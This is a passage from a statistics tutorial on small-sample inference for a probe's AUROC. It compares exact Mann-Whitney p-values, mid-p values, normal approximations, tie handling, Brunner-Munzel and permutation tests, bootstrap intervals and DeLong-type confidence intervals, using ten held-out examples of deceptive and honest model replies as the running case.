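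Mid-p values do not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. An AUROC of 0.12 or 0.88 has a two-sided mid-p of 0.044, so a researcher who applies the 5% threshold to mid-p values will reject the null hypothesis whenever U ≤ 3 or U ≥ 22. That happens in 14 of the 252 placements, or 5.6%. The excess is small at five against five but can be large in smaller sets. At three against three, complete separation has a mid-p of exactly 0.05 but occurs 10% of the time by chance. A mid-p value can be useful alongside the exact one, but it should not be the basis for announcing a finding from ten examples.

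### The normal approximation

Many programs replace the exact distribution of U with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. At five against five, U has mean 12.5 and standard deviation 4.79, so U = 4 gives z = −8.5/4.79 = −1.78 and a two-sided p-value of 0.076. A continuity correction moves U half a unit towards the mean, because the normal curve is smooth while the exact distribution has separate steps. This gives z = −8/4.79 = −1.67 and p = 0.095, which agrees with the exact value.

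| U | Exact two-sided p | Mid-p | Normal, corrected | Normal, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.117 |

Without the continuity correction, the normal approximation is close to the mid-p value in the middle of the distribution and, like the mid-p value, wrongly falls below 5% at U = 3, where it gives 0.047 instead of the exact 0.056. With the correction, the approximation agrees with the exact test at the 5% level for every value of U, but it gives 0.012 instead of 0.008 for complete separation, which is therefore no longer significant at the 1% level. In a small example in the documentation for SciPy, a scientific library for Python, the correction raises the approximate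 p-value from 0.086 to 0.111.

In smaller sets, the approximation can return impossible p-values. At three against three, complete separation gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.0495, although the lowest possible exact two-sided p-value is 0.10. A message to R's developers, *Errors in wilcox family functions*, describes the approximation's p-values as very distorted, especially in the tails. R now offers up to three further correction terms for the approximation. With ten examples the approximation is unnecessary, because a computer can go through all 252 placements almost instantly.

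### Ties

Projections onto a probe direction rarely tie exactly, but rounding them, for example to two decimal places, can create ties. Converting them to probabilities with a logistic probe can too, because in single precision the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17. Ranking by the unrounded projection avoids both problems.

When scores tie, the exact test still works, but the table for untied data does not apply. Tied examples share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the researcher recomputes U for all 252 placements with those ranks. Suppose the third example in P P P N P N N P N N, a positive, has the same score as the fourth, a negative. Both get rank 3.5, and the pair counts one half, so U rises from 4 to 4.5. Of the 252 placements, 14 have U ≤ 4.5, so the two-sided p-value is 28/252 = 0.111. The untied table has no entry for 4.5. Rounding down to 4 would give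 0.095, and rounding up to 5 would give 0.151.

R Project's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test with Confidence Interval on Mann-Whitney Parameter*, the documentation for a function in the add-on package asht, gives two definitions of the two-sided p-value. One doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, and the other counts every placement whose AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one. The two may differ when there are ties, but not at five against five, because swapping the labels makes the distribution symmetric even with ties. With three positives and seven negatives, ties can make them differ, so the plan should specify which definition it uses.

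Heavy ties make the normal approximation worse. Suppose a probe outputs only yes or no and gets all ten examples right. The exact two-sided p-value is still 2/252 = 0.008, the smallest possible at this sample size. The usual correction for ties reduces the standard deviation of U to 4.17, and the normal approximation then gives 0.004, half the exact value, even with the continuity correction. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) avoids this by using the exact distribution given the observed ties. The study compares repeated runs of simulated societies, many of which end with identical outcomes. It excludes comparisons with fewer than three runs on either side and those in which all values are identical.

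### What software does by default

Two programs can return different p-values for the same ten scores. According to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the function wilcox.test computes an exact p-value by default if the samples contain fewer than 50 values, even with ties. This handling of ties is a recent change, listed in the notes for version 4.6.0 that R-hub reproduces. Earlier versions warned that they could not compute an exact p-value with ties, then used the normal approximation. In an automated comparison by CRAN (2025), the archive of R packages, the exact p-value for one tied dataset is 0.0151 and the approximate one is 0.0178.

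The difference between the exact and approximate p-values can be larger with fewer examples. A message to R's developers titled *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test* compares 1, 1, 5 with 10, 11, and then 1, 2, 5 with the same pair. The second group is above the first in both cases, so the exact p-value is 2/10 = 0.20 each time. But the tie in the first dataset made `wilcox.test` use the approximation, which gives 0.14.

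By default, SciPy's mannwhitneyu function chooses a method based on sample size and ties, and uses the normal approximation when scores are tied. If a user requests the exact method, the function does not correct for ties and gives no warning. The documentation suggests a permutation test for small samples with ties. SciPy draws 9,999 random permutations by default, but uses every permutation if there are fewer than that, so the result is exact at five against five.

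R's current documentation also describes a setting that rounds scores to seven significant digits before ranking them, so that tiny differences do not break ties. When projections share a large offset, this rounding can create ties, such as between 20481.003 and 20481.004. Subtracting the offset from every score first prevents this without changing their order.

Any new tool is worth checking on the ten-example ranking, where it should give a two-sided p-value of 0.095. DiscreteTests' *NEWS* (2026), the change log of another R package, records a September 2026 fix to a function that had used the variance of U instead of the standard deviation in its normal approximation. At five against five, that mistake would mean dividing by 22.9 instead of 4.79, which would change the p-value from 0.095 to 0.73.

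### Two different null hypotheses

If positives and negatives have the same distribution of scores, the 252 placements are equally likely and the true AUROC is 0.5. But a true AUROC of 0.5 doesn't imply that the distributions are the same. Two normal distributions with the same mean and different standard deviations also give 0.5, because a new positive is equally likely to score above or below a new negative.

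Sources disagree about which hypothesis the test addresses. Mann and Whitney tested whether the two distributions are identical, and the asht documentation describes the test the same way. R's documentation describes a test of whether one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. Garrocho-Rangel and colleagues describe a comparison of medians, which is a common simplification, but U does not measure a difference in medians. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the proper null hypothesis is a true AUROC of 0.5. He cites a 1951 proof by David van Dantzig that, at small enough significance levels and with a large sample, the test detects any departure from 0.5 and no other kind of difference.

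Grendár's simulation illustrates this with two normal distributions centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 3. Over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 examples of each class, the AUROC averaged 0.500, so it does not reflect the difference in spread even in large samples. Its standard deviation was 0.0155, compared with 0.0129 from the formula for identical distributions. Because that formula underestimates the variation, a test based on it would wrongly reject an AUROC of 0.5 about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

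Grendár is right about what U responds to, but the exact p-value is calculated by assuming that the two distributions are identical. If the true AUROC is 0.5 but the spreads differ, p-values below 0.05 may occur more than 5% of the time.

At five against five, unequal spread in the two classes has a limited effect on the test's error rate. In an extreme case, the positives vary enormously and the negatives hardly at all, with both classes centred on the same value. Each positive is then equally likely to land above all the negatives or below all of them. All five land on the same side 6.3% of the time (2/32), so complete separation is more common than the 0.8% expected under the exact test. Every other outcome has an AUROC between 0.2 and 0.8, which is not significant. The error rate of the two-sided 5% test therefore rises from 3.2% to 6.3%.

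With two such positives and eight such negatives, both positives land on the same side half the time, so half of all held-out sets would show complete separation and a p-value of 0.044 even though the true AUROC is 0.5. With three positives and seven negatives, this happens a quarter of the time, with a p-value of 0.017. If both classes are normal and the positives' standard deviation is only three times the negatives', complete separation at two against eight still occurs about 22% of the time.

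Probe data can easily look like this. If a probe detects some kinds of deception strongly but scores others below honest replies, a mixed handful of deceptive replies will have widely scattered scores, while routine honest replies cluster together. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 across deception datasets, which suggests that such mixtures are realistic. Adding easily collected negatives to two or three positives is most dangerous in this situation.

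### The Brunner-Munzel test

In 2000, Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel proposed a test of whether the true AUROC is 0.5 that doesn't assume the two classes have the same distribution. It estimates the variability of the AUROC separately from each class.

For each positive, compute the share of negatives below it. For each negative, compute the share of positives above it. Both lists average to the AUROC. In P P P N P N N P N N, the shares are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 for the positives and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 for the negatives. Their sample variances are s₊² = 0.068 and s₋² = 0.028. The statistic is

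T = (AUROC − 0.5) / √(s₊²/m + s₋²/n)

so here T = −0.34 / √(0.0136 + 0.0056) = −2.45. The test compares T with a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. The degrees of freedom depend on the two variances, and with five examples per class they are

4(s₊² + s₋²)² / (s₊⁴ + s₋⁴)

which comes to 6.8 for these data. The two-sided p-value is 0.045.

So a ranking with an exact p-value of 0.095 becomes significant under the Brunner-Munzel test, even though the ten examples contain no stronger evidence than before. The t distribution is a poor approximation in such a small sample. If the two distributions are identical, the test rejects at the 5% level for 20 of the 252 placements (7.9%) and at the 1% level for 10 (4.0%), counting complete separation as a rejection. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis,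 Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) reports simulations with at least 15 observations per group in which the test also rejected too often in small samples, especially at strict significance levels. Its error rate approached the nominal level as the samples grew.

Under complete separation, the share of negatives below each positive is always 1, as is the share of positives above each negative, so both variances are zero and T is undefined. A program may then return an error or a missing value for the best result a probe can achieve. Schüürhuis and colleagues give stability in this case as one reason for proposing an alternative, the C-squared test.

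The percentile bootstrap also gives a more favourable result than the exact test on these ten examples, since the lower end of its 95% interval is just above 0.5.

### The studentized permutation test

Karin Neubert and Brunner proposed a test that keeps Brunner and Munzel's statistic T but drops the t distribution. It computes T for rearrangements of the labels and compares the observed T with the results. Statisticians call this a studentized permutation test because T is the effect divided by its estimated standard error.

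With ten examples, one can compute T for all 252 placements. If complete separation counts as the most extreme value, ten placements have T at or below −2.45 and ten more are at least as extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 20/252 = 0.079. This is slightly lower than the ordinary exact p-value because two of the placements with U = 4 no longer count as equally extreme. In one, all four correct pairs involve the same positive, and in the other, they all involve the same negative. This concentration in one example makes the estimated standard error larger and T closer to zero.

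Three placements, including the observed one, have exactly the same T. Rounding errors can make a program treat the other two as less extreme, which would lower the p-value to 16/252 = 0.063. The comparison therefore needs a small tolerance. Schüürhuis and colleagues point out that the usual formula can return a p-value of zero when permutations are drawn at random. Listing all 252 placements avoids this.

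If the distributions are identical, this test never exceeds its nominal error rate, for the same reason as the ordinary exact test. If they differ but the true AUROC is 0.5, it is only approximately valid, and the approximation improves as the samples grow. In simulations by Schüürhuis and colleagues, it generally controlled errors better than the Brunner-Munzel test, but it still rejected too often when the smaller group had the larger variance and too rarely when the larger group did. They report that earlier work found good error control in smaller samples too. Grendár's software uses a studentized permutation test when there are fewer than 20 examples in total.

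For a balanced set of ten, the ordinary exact test is a sensible main analysis, and the studentized version is a useful check when one class is much more spread out than the other. The researcher should specify in the plan which test decides the result. Neither test helps when there are only two scattered positives and eight tightly clustered negatives. If both positives rank at the top, both tests give p = 0.044 because that is the most extreme ranking. The researcher needs more positives to tell whether the probe ranks such examples reliably or whether these two happened to fall on the same side.

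## Bootstrap intervals and why they disagree with the exact test

Papers on probes usually report a 95% bootstrap interval to give a range of plausible values for the true AUROC, which an exact p-value doesn't provide. Vera, for example, reports AUROCs with intervals from 1,000 resamples. With ten held-out examples, such an interval is too narrow and can exclude 0.5 even when the exact test finds no significant difference from chance.

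### The percentile bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap treats the held-out examples as if they were the whole population and draws new datasets from them. For five positives and five negatives, the procedure is:

1. Draw five positives from the five held-out positives with replacement, so that some may appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw five negatives from the held-out negatives in the same way.
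3. Compute the AUROC of the ten drawn examples.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The values at the two cuts are the ends of the interval.

Statisticians call this bootstrap stratified because it draws from each class separately.

One resample of P P P N P N N P N N might contain the positives with ranks 1, 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the negatives with ranks 4, 6, 6, 9 and 10. Each copy of the positive with rank 8 scores higher than three negatives, and the other positives score higher than none, so U = 6 and the AUROC is 0.24.

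Each class allows 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered draws, which makes 9,765,625 combinations. Many of them differ only in order. A set of n different scores gives C(2n − 1, n) different resamples, as Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, notes. That is 126 for n = 5, so there are only 126 × 126 = 15,876 different pairs of resamples, and a computer can go through all of them. Dugas and Gadoury (2009), in *Pointwise exact bootstrap distributions of ROC curves*, call the result an exact bootstrap distribution, because random resampling would approach it as the number of resamples grew without limit. (The word "exact" here means only that there is no resampling noise. It doesn't guarantee the coverage of the interval.)

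The 95% bootstrap interval for the ten examples runs from 0 to 0.48. The lower end is 0 because 16.7% of resamples have an AUROC of 0. The upper end is 0.48 because 3.5% of resamples have an AUROC of at least 0.48, but only 1.7% have one of at least 0.52. The interval excludes 0.5, so a researcher who reads it as a test will conclude that the direction ranks examples in reverse. Doubling the 1.7% gives a bootstrap p-value of 0.034, while the exact two-sided p-value is 0.095.

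### Two standard deviations

The two methods disagree because they measure the spread of the AUROC under different assumptions. The bootstrap measures it around the observed ranking. Let A be the observed AUROC. Let v₊ and v₋ be the variances of the shares from the Brunner-Munzel test (negatives below each positive, positives above each negative), dividing by the number of examples in the class instead of one less. The standard deviation of the AUROC across resamples is then

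√( [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)v₊ + (m − 1)v₋] / (mn) )

With A = 0.16, v₊ = 0.0544 and v₋ = 0.0224, the bootstrap's standard deviation is √(0.4416/25) = 0.13. The exact test assumes no relation between scores and labels, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19. The observed AUROC is 0.34 below 0.5, which is 2.6 of the bootstrap's standard deviations and 1.8 of the exact test's.

The bootstrap's standard deviation is smaller mainly because an AUROC near 0 has little room to vary. Three of the five positives have no negatives below them, so they add nothing to U however often the bootstrap draws them. A smaller part of the difference arises because the bootstrap treats the sample as the population. Five examples are typically less spread out than the population they came from, which is why the usual estimate of a variance divides by n − 1.

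Both calculations are correct. The bootstrap approximates how much the AUROC would vary across held-out sets if the true AUROC were about 0.16. But testing whether a useless direction could have produced this ranking requires the spread for such a direction, which is larger.

A bootstrap can also resample under the assumption that scores are unrelated to labels. Dobler and Pauly (2018), in *Bootstrap- and Permutation-Based Inference for the Mann-Whitney Effect*, study survival times in two groups and estimate the probability that a member of one group outlives a member of the other, which is how the true AUROC is defined. They pool the groups, draw both new groups from the pool, and divide each resampled effect by its own estimated standard error. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each of three pairs of distributions with a true value of 0.5. With ten subjects per group and complete data,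 the 95% intervals contained 0.5 in 93.7 to 94.3% of datasets. When they permuted the group labels instead, the intervals contained it in 94.6 to 95.0%. They also tried resampling within each group, as the stratified bootstrap does, and report that the error rates were still too far from 5%. Their simulations don't cover true values far from 0.5, so we can't tell from them how well these intervals would work for a good probe.

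### The false-positive rate

Other rankings give the same result as the ten-example ranking. The interval lies entirely below 0.5 if fewer than 2.5% of resamples have U of at least 13. That share is between 1.2% and 2.2% for the five rankings with U = 4, and between 3.5% and 5.8% for the seven rankings with U = 5. Swapping a positive with the negative just above it can never lower the AUROC of a resample, so the intervals also exclude 0.5 for rankings with U below 4 and include it for rankings with U between 6 and 20.

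With five positives and five negatives, the percentile interval excludes 0.5 when U is at most 4 or at least 21. If scores are unrelated to labels and don't tie, this happens in 24 of the 252 equally likely rankings, or 9.5%, while the exact test at the 5% level rejects in 3.2%. The interval should contain the true AUROC 95% of the time, but in this case it contains the true value of 0.5 only 90.5% of the time.

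Using the interval as a test amounts to running the one-sided 5% test in both directions, so the actual false positive rate is nearly twice the stated rate.

### Why more resamples don't help

Random resampling adds some noise to the ends of the interval. For example, the ranking P P P P N N N N P N also has an AUROC of 0.16, and just under 2.2% of all its resamples have an AUROC above 0.5. In a run with 1,000 resamples, this share will exceed 2.5% about a fifth of the time, and the interval will then include 0.5. With 100,000 resamples, this will almost never happen. Using more resamples makes the interval reproducible, but it is still too narrow.

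Tasche attributes part of the problem to the small number of different resamples, but this is not the main cause. He found that 1,000 draws from five scores produced only 117 different samples on average, and he expects bootstrap intervals to become less reliable with six or fewer scores in the smaller class. However, going through all the resamples of the ten examples still gives an interval of 0 to 0.48. He also found poor coverage in simulations with 15 examples in the smaller class, which surprised him because 15 scores allow more than 77 million different resamples. Resampling only reuses the observed scores, so it cannot show how a new example would score.

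### Complete separation

If every held-out positive scores above every negative, the same is true in every resample, so each resample has an AUROC of 1 and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1. If every positive scores below every negative, the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, a zero-width interval would mean that ten examples had determined the true AUROC exactly.

A single misordered pair changes the bootstrap interval abruptly. With one such pair (U = 24), the observed AUROC is 0.96 and the interval runs from 0.76 to 1. With none (U = 25), the lower end of the interval rises to 1, while the exact two-sided p-value only falls from 0.016 to 0.008.

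Good probes will often produce complete separation on a held-out set of ten. To see how often, suppose the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, and the positives have the larger mean. The ratio of the two means is then r = AUROC/(1 − AUROC), where AUROC is the true value. Go through the ten scores from the lowest upwards. As long as k negatives and all five positives remain, the next score belongs to a negative with probability

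kr / (kr + 5)

Multiplying these probabilities for k = 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the chance that all the negatives come first. This chance is 12% if the true AUROC is 0.8, 34% if it is 0.9 and 57% if it is 0.95. When this happens, the interval contains only 1 and misses the true value. If the true AUROC is 0.95, the nominal 95% interval therefore contains it at most 43% of the time. Other score distributions would give somewhat different figures.

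### Resamples that lose a class

Some programs ignore the labels when resampling and draw ten examples from all ten. A resample may then contain no positives or no negatives, in which case its AUROC is undefined. The program may stop with an error, return a missing value, or silently drop the resample. Dugas and Gadoury stratify their bootstrap to avoid undefined AUROCs.

With five positives and five negatives, only one resample in 512 is missing a class, although about one in nine has two or fewer examples of one class. Missing classes are much more common when the data are imbalanced. The share of resamples with no positives is 11% for two positives and eight negatives, and 35% for one positive and nine negatives. Stratified resampling also fits the design of the ten-example test, which fixed the number of prompts in each class in advance.

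However, stratifying can't supply variation that the sample lacks. With one positive, a stratified bootstrap draws that positive every time, so the interval reflects only the variation among negatives. Suppose the positive scores above eight of nine negatives, for an AUROC of 0.89. The percentile interval runs from 0.67 to 1, which suggests that the probe works, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.40. A single positive would rank in the top two of ten 20% of the time by chance, and the two-sided test doubles that probability.

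### Other bootstrap intervals

Software often offers several ways to compute an interval from the same resamples. The basic bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed AUROC, A, so a percentile interval from L to H becomes 2A − H to 2A − L. For the ten examples this gives −0.16 to 0.32, or 0 to 0.32 after removing impossible values, which excludes 0.5 by an even larger margin than the percentile interval does. Tasche used this type of interval. In one of his simulated datasets, with five examples in the smaller class, the observed AUROC was 0.952 and the interval ran from 0.914 to 1, missing the true AUROC of 0.714.

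The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the resamples but cuts them off at different percentiles. It makes two corrections. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resamples that fall below the observed AUROC, so it is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration a measures skewness, using how much the AUROC changes when each example is left out. To find the upper end of a 95% interval, BCa replaces the 97.5th percentile with the percentile

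Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lower end uses −1.96 instead of 1.96.

For the ten examples, a = 0.055. The value of z₀ depends on how a program counts ties, since 49.9% of resamples fall below an AUROC of 0.16 and another 14.2% equal it. A program that counts only the resamples below 0.16 gets z₀ ≈ 0 and uses the 98.6th percentile as the upper limit, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.52. A program that also counts half of the ties gets z₀ = 0.18 and uses the 99.5th percentile, which gives 0 to 0.64. Both intervals include 0.5, which agrees with the exact test.

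This agreement isn't dependable. The ranking P P P N N P P N N N has the same AUROC and the same exact p-value, but a program that ignores ties gives it a BCa interval of 0 to 0.48. The correction also fails under complete separation. Leaving out one example never changes the AUROC, so the acceleration is zero divided by zero. Even with another value for the acceleration, every percentile of the resampled AUROCs would be the same.

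The bootstrap-t method addresses a different weakness, which is that the standard error is itself uncertain in a small sample. For each resample it computes

t* = (A* − A) / se*

where A* is the AUROC of the resample and se* is the standard error estimated from that resample alone. It then uses the percentiles of t* in place of the normal curve's ±1.96. The upper end of the interval is A minus the 2.5th percentile of t* times the standard error from the original data.

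This fails with ten examples. If the standard error comes from the variances of the shares, as in the Brunner-Munzel test, it is zero in every completely separated resample. Here 16.7% of resamples are completely separated, all with an AUROC of 0. In each of them t* is −0.16 divided by zero, or minus infinity, so the 2.5th percentile of t* is also minus infinity and the upper end of the interval is infinite. Capping it at 1 gives an interval that includes 0.5 but is almost uninformative. If a program drops these resamples instead, it removes the most extreme sixth of the distribution it was meant to measure.

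### Coverage in simulations

To measure coverage, statisticians simulate data from a population with a known true value and count how often the interval contains that value. Tasche did this for credit scores, where the rare class is borrowers who default. He drew both classes from normal distributions with a true AUROC of 0.716. Each dataset contained 250 non-defaulters and between 5 and 50 defaulters. For each number of defaulters, he simulated 100 datasets and drew 999 resamples from each.

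| Defaulters | Bootstrap interval contains true AUROC | Normal interval contains true AUROC | Bootstrap interval excludes 0.5 | Exact test rejects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 62 | 43 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 76 | 71 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 90 | 87 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are counts out of 100 datasets, and the normal interval is a standard approximation based on an estimated standard error. With 100 datasets, a coverage near 82% is uncertain by about plus or minus four percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring rows could easily be noise, but the shortfall at five defaulters is too large for that.

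The last two columns show the same disagreement as the ten examples. With five defaulters, the bootstrap interval excluded 0.5 in 62 datasets and the exact test rejected in 43. The true AUROC was 0.716, so excluding 0.5 was correct each time, but a test that rejects too easily will also detect more real effects. Tasche interprets the bootstrap's higher count as a sign that its intervals are too narrow, and the coverage supports this.

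Tasche repeated the experiment with 17 rating grades instead of continuous scores, so many borrowers had tied scores. With five defaulters, coverage fell to 74% for the bootstrap and 81% for the normal interval. He also tried smoothing the scores before computing the AUROC, but coverage barely changed, at 81% for continuous scores and 73% for grades. All of these datasets had 250 examples in the larger class. A set with five examples in each class adds uncertainty because it has only five negatives.

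The same problem occurs with simpler measures in language model evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy and test size. On small tests, percentile bootstrap intervals for accuracy contained the true value far less often than they should have, even with 10,000 resamples. The same was true for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

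Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracy from a uniform distribution, which makes every number of correct answers from 0 to N equally likely. A model therefore gets all N questions right or all N wrong with probability 2/(N + 1). The bootstrap interval then has zero width and misses the true accuracy. This happens in 50% of datasets with three questions, 18% with ten and 2% with 100, so coverage can't exceed 50% with three questions or 82% with ten, whatever the nominal level. They also found zero-width intervals in real results from a 15-question mathematics competition.

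These figures don't apply directly to AUROC because, unlike accuracy, it isn't a simple average. But an AUROC of 1 on a small held-out set causes the same failure as a perfect score on a small test.

### Larger and clustered samples

The disagreement shrinks as the held-out set grows. In Tasche's simulations with continuous scores, the bootstrap interval contained the true AUROC in 93 to 97% of datasets once there were at least 20 defaulters. From 25 defaulters on, the interval excluded 0.5 almost exactly as often as the exact test rejected. With rating grades, coverage varied more, from 88 to 94% over the same sizes.

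This happens because a larger sample can detect smaller departures from 0.5, and near 0.5 the two standard deviations are nearly equal. At 50 against 50, a two-sided test becomes significant at an AUROC of about 0.61. If the scores follow exponential distributions with that true AUROC, the standard deviation of the held-out AUROC is 0.056, compared with 0.058 for scores unrelated to the labels. At five against five, the test is significant only if the AUROC is at least 0.92 or at most 0.08, and the two standard deviations differ most near 0 and 1.

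Many probe studies fall between these sizes. Vera trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using 200 questions for each combination of model and benchmark and holding out 40 of them. Models answering directly were right 34% of the time on average, so a typical held-out set would contain about 14 positives and 26 negatives. Tasche's coverage of 86 to 88% with 10 or 15 defaulters suggests that intervals from such a set may be somewhat too narrow. Vera interprets the probe results cautiously, though mainly because the probes had far more inputs than training examples.

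With enough data, the bootstrap's advantage is that a researcher can resample the independent units and repeat the whole calculation, however complicated. If each prompt has several replies, some deceptive and some honest, the researcher can resample whole prompts and recompute the AUROC each time. The ordinary exact test has no equally simple version for this case, because shuffling the labels of single replies would ignore which replies share a prompt. Resampling whole units worked well in Pang and colleagues' simulations, which had 100 units.

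The bootstrap is also convenient for comparing two probes on the same held-out examples. Each resample gives two AUROCs, and the interval is for the difference between them. The researcher has to resample both scores of an example together, because the same examples tend to be easy for both probes. Dugas and Gadoury make this point about fraud detection, where both models usually give an obvious fraud a high score.

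Standard intervals for clustered data need many clusters to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped by task, as when several questions concern one passage of text. On small tests, even normal intervals with the usual correction for clustering contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had about the right coverage at every test size.

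## Which confidence interval to report for a small held-out set

An exact p-value of 0.095 gives no range of plausible values for the true AUROC, and with ten examples the percentile bootstrap gives a range that is too narrow. Several formulas produce an interval without resampling, but on the ten examples some of these intervals contain 0.5 and others do not. A researcher who chooses the formula after seeing the data can therefore pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

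In what follows, A is the held-out AUROC and φ is a candidate value for the true AUROC. All the intervals are 95% intervals.

### DeLong and Hanley-McNeil

The DeLong interval, named after a 1988 paper by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, uses the same standard error as the Brunner-Munzel test:

A ± 1.96 × √(s₊²/m + s₋²/n)

For P P P N P N N P N N, that test's variances were s₊² = 0.068 for the positives and s₋² = 0.028 for the negatives, so the standard error is √0.0192 = 0.139 and the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.43. The interval excludes 0.5, but it extends below 0, the minimum possible AUROC.

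The formula assumes that A is roughly normal around the true value and that the standard error is about right. Neither is safe with five examples per class. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, show that DeLong's variance is biased in small samples. When scores don't tie, it is too large on average. They give an unbiased alternative,

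[ (Q₊ + Q₋)/(mn) − A(1 − A) ] / ((m − 1)(n − 1))

where Q₊ is the sum of squared deviations of the number of negatives below each positive, and Q₋ is the same for the number of positives above each negative. In the ten examples Q₊ = 6.8 and Q₋ = 2.8, so the estimate is (0.384 − 0.1344)/16 = 0.0156 instead of 0.0192.

Correcting only the bias would make the DeLong interval worse, because it would shrink to −0.08 to 0.40. Schüürhuis and colleagues make the same point about the Brunner-Munzel test, whose overestimated variance partly offsets its tendency to reject too often. Grendár combines an unbiased variance, which also comes to 0.0156 here, with a t distribution. Its estimated degrees of freedom are only 2.8 for these data, which raises the upper end to about 0.58. He calls this estimate of the degrees of freedom a practical heuristic.

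Hanley and McNeil proposed a variance in 1982 that depends only on A and the class sizes:

A(1 − A)/(mn) × [ 1 + (m − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n − 1)A/(1 + A) ]

This is the correct variance if both classes have exponential scores and A is the true AUROC. Hanley and McNeil wanted a conservative formula, so they chose exponential distributions, which gave the largest variance of those they looked at. Brunner and Konietschke object that other distributions give an even larger variance, and that the formula isn't guaranteed to converge to the correct variance when scores aren't exponential. For the ten examples, the variance is 0.0182 and the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.42.

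### DeLong on the logit scale

An interval can't leave the range from 0 to 1 if one computes it on the logit scale and converts the ends back. The logit of A is ln(A/(1 − A)). Near A, a small change in AUROC changes the logit by 1/(A(1 − A)) times as much, so the interval on the logit scale is

ln(A/(1 − A)) ± 1.96 × SE/(A(1 − A))

where SE is DeLong's standard error. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a randomised trial of pain relief after hip surgery, uses this method for its effect sizes.

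For the ten examples, the logit is −1.66 and its standard error is 0.139/0.1344 = 1.03. The limits are −3.68 and 0.36, which convert back to AUROCs of 0.02 and 0.59. Unlike the DeLong interval, this interval includes 0.5, although both use the same data and the same standard error for the AUROC.

In small samples the logit transformation can overcorrect. If the held-out AUROC were 0.08, the exact p-value would be 0.032, but the logit interval would run from 0.01 to 0.51 and so include 0.5, the chance level.

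### The Birnbaum-Klose bound

Another approach avoids estimating the variance. Birnbaum and Klose proved in 1957 that, whatever the score distributions, the variance of the held-out AUROC is at most

φ(1 − φ) / min(m, n)

The variance gets this large only when one class is badly split. For example, if each deceptive reply scores either above all the honest ones, with probability φ, or below all of them, the AUROC is the share of deceptive replies that score above. Five deceptive replies then give only as much information as five tosses of a biased coin, and adding more honest replies doesn't help.

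The interval consists of every φ whose distance from A is at most 1.96 of these worst-case standard deviations. Solving the quadratic equation gives the two ends:

[ 2A + h ± √(h² + 4hA(1 − A)) ] / (2(1 + h)), with h = 3.84/min(m, n)

This interval is the Wilson interval for a proportion, with the size of the smaller class as the number of trials. The constant 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For the ten examples, h is 0.768 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.59.

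The interval requires no assumption about the shape or spread of the scores, but it does treat A as approximately normal. It is also wider than necessary for most data, because few probes split a class this completely.

### The C-squared interval

Schüürhuis and colleagues replace the worst case with an estimate of how close the data come to it. They compute

q = unbiased variance / (A(1 − A))

and use the same formula for the two ends, with h = 3.84q. The bound corresponds to q = 1/min(m, n), or 0.2 at five against five. In the ten examples q is only 0.0156/0.1344 = 0.116, so h falls to 0.446 and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.49.

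This interval just excludes 0.5, and the corresponding C-squared test gives p = 0.046. But q depends on the exact ranking and is very unstable with so few examples. The ranking P P P P N N N N P N also has an AUROC of 0.16 and the same exact p-value, but its C-squared interval extends to 0.58.

The method relies on A being approximately normal, so its inventors simulated no group smaller than 15. For smaller groups, they recommend the studentized permutation method. To get an interval from that method, we multiply DeLong's standard error by cut-offs from the permuted values of T instead of 1.96. With all 252 placements, the cut-off is 2.93, so the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.57. It includes 0.5, which agrees with the studentized permutation test's p-value of 0.079.

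### Agreement between the interval and the test

Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, call an interval compatible with a test if it excludes 0.5 exactly when the test rejects, which at 95% confidence means when p is below 0.05. Without compatibility, a paper may report p = 0.095 next to an interval whose upper limit is 0.43, and readers won't know which to believe. Fay and Malinovsky note that existing intervals were not compatible with either the exact Mann-Whitney test or the normal approximation with a continuity correction.

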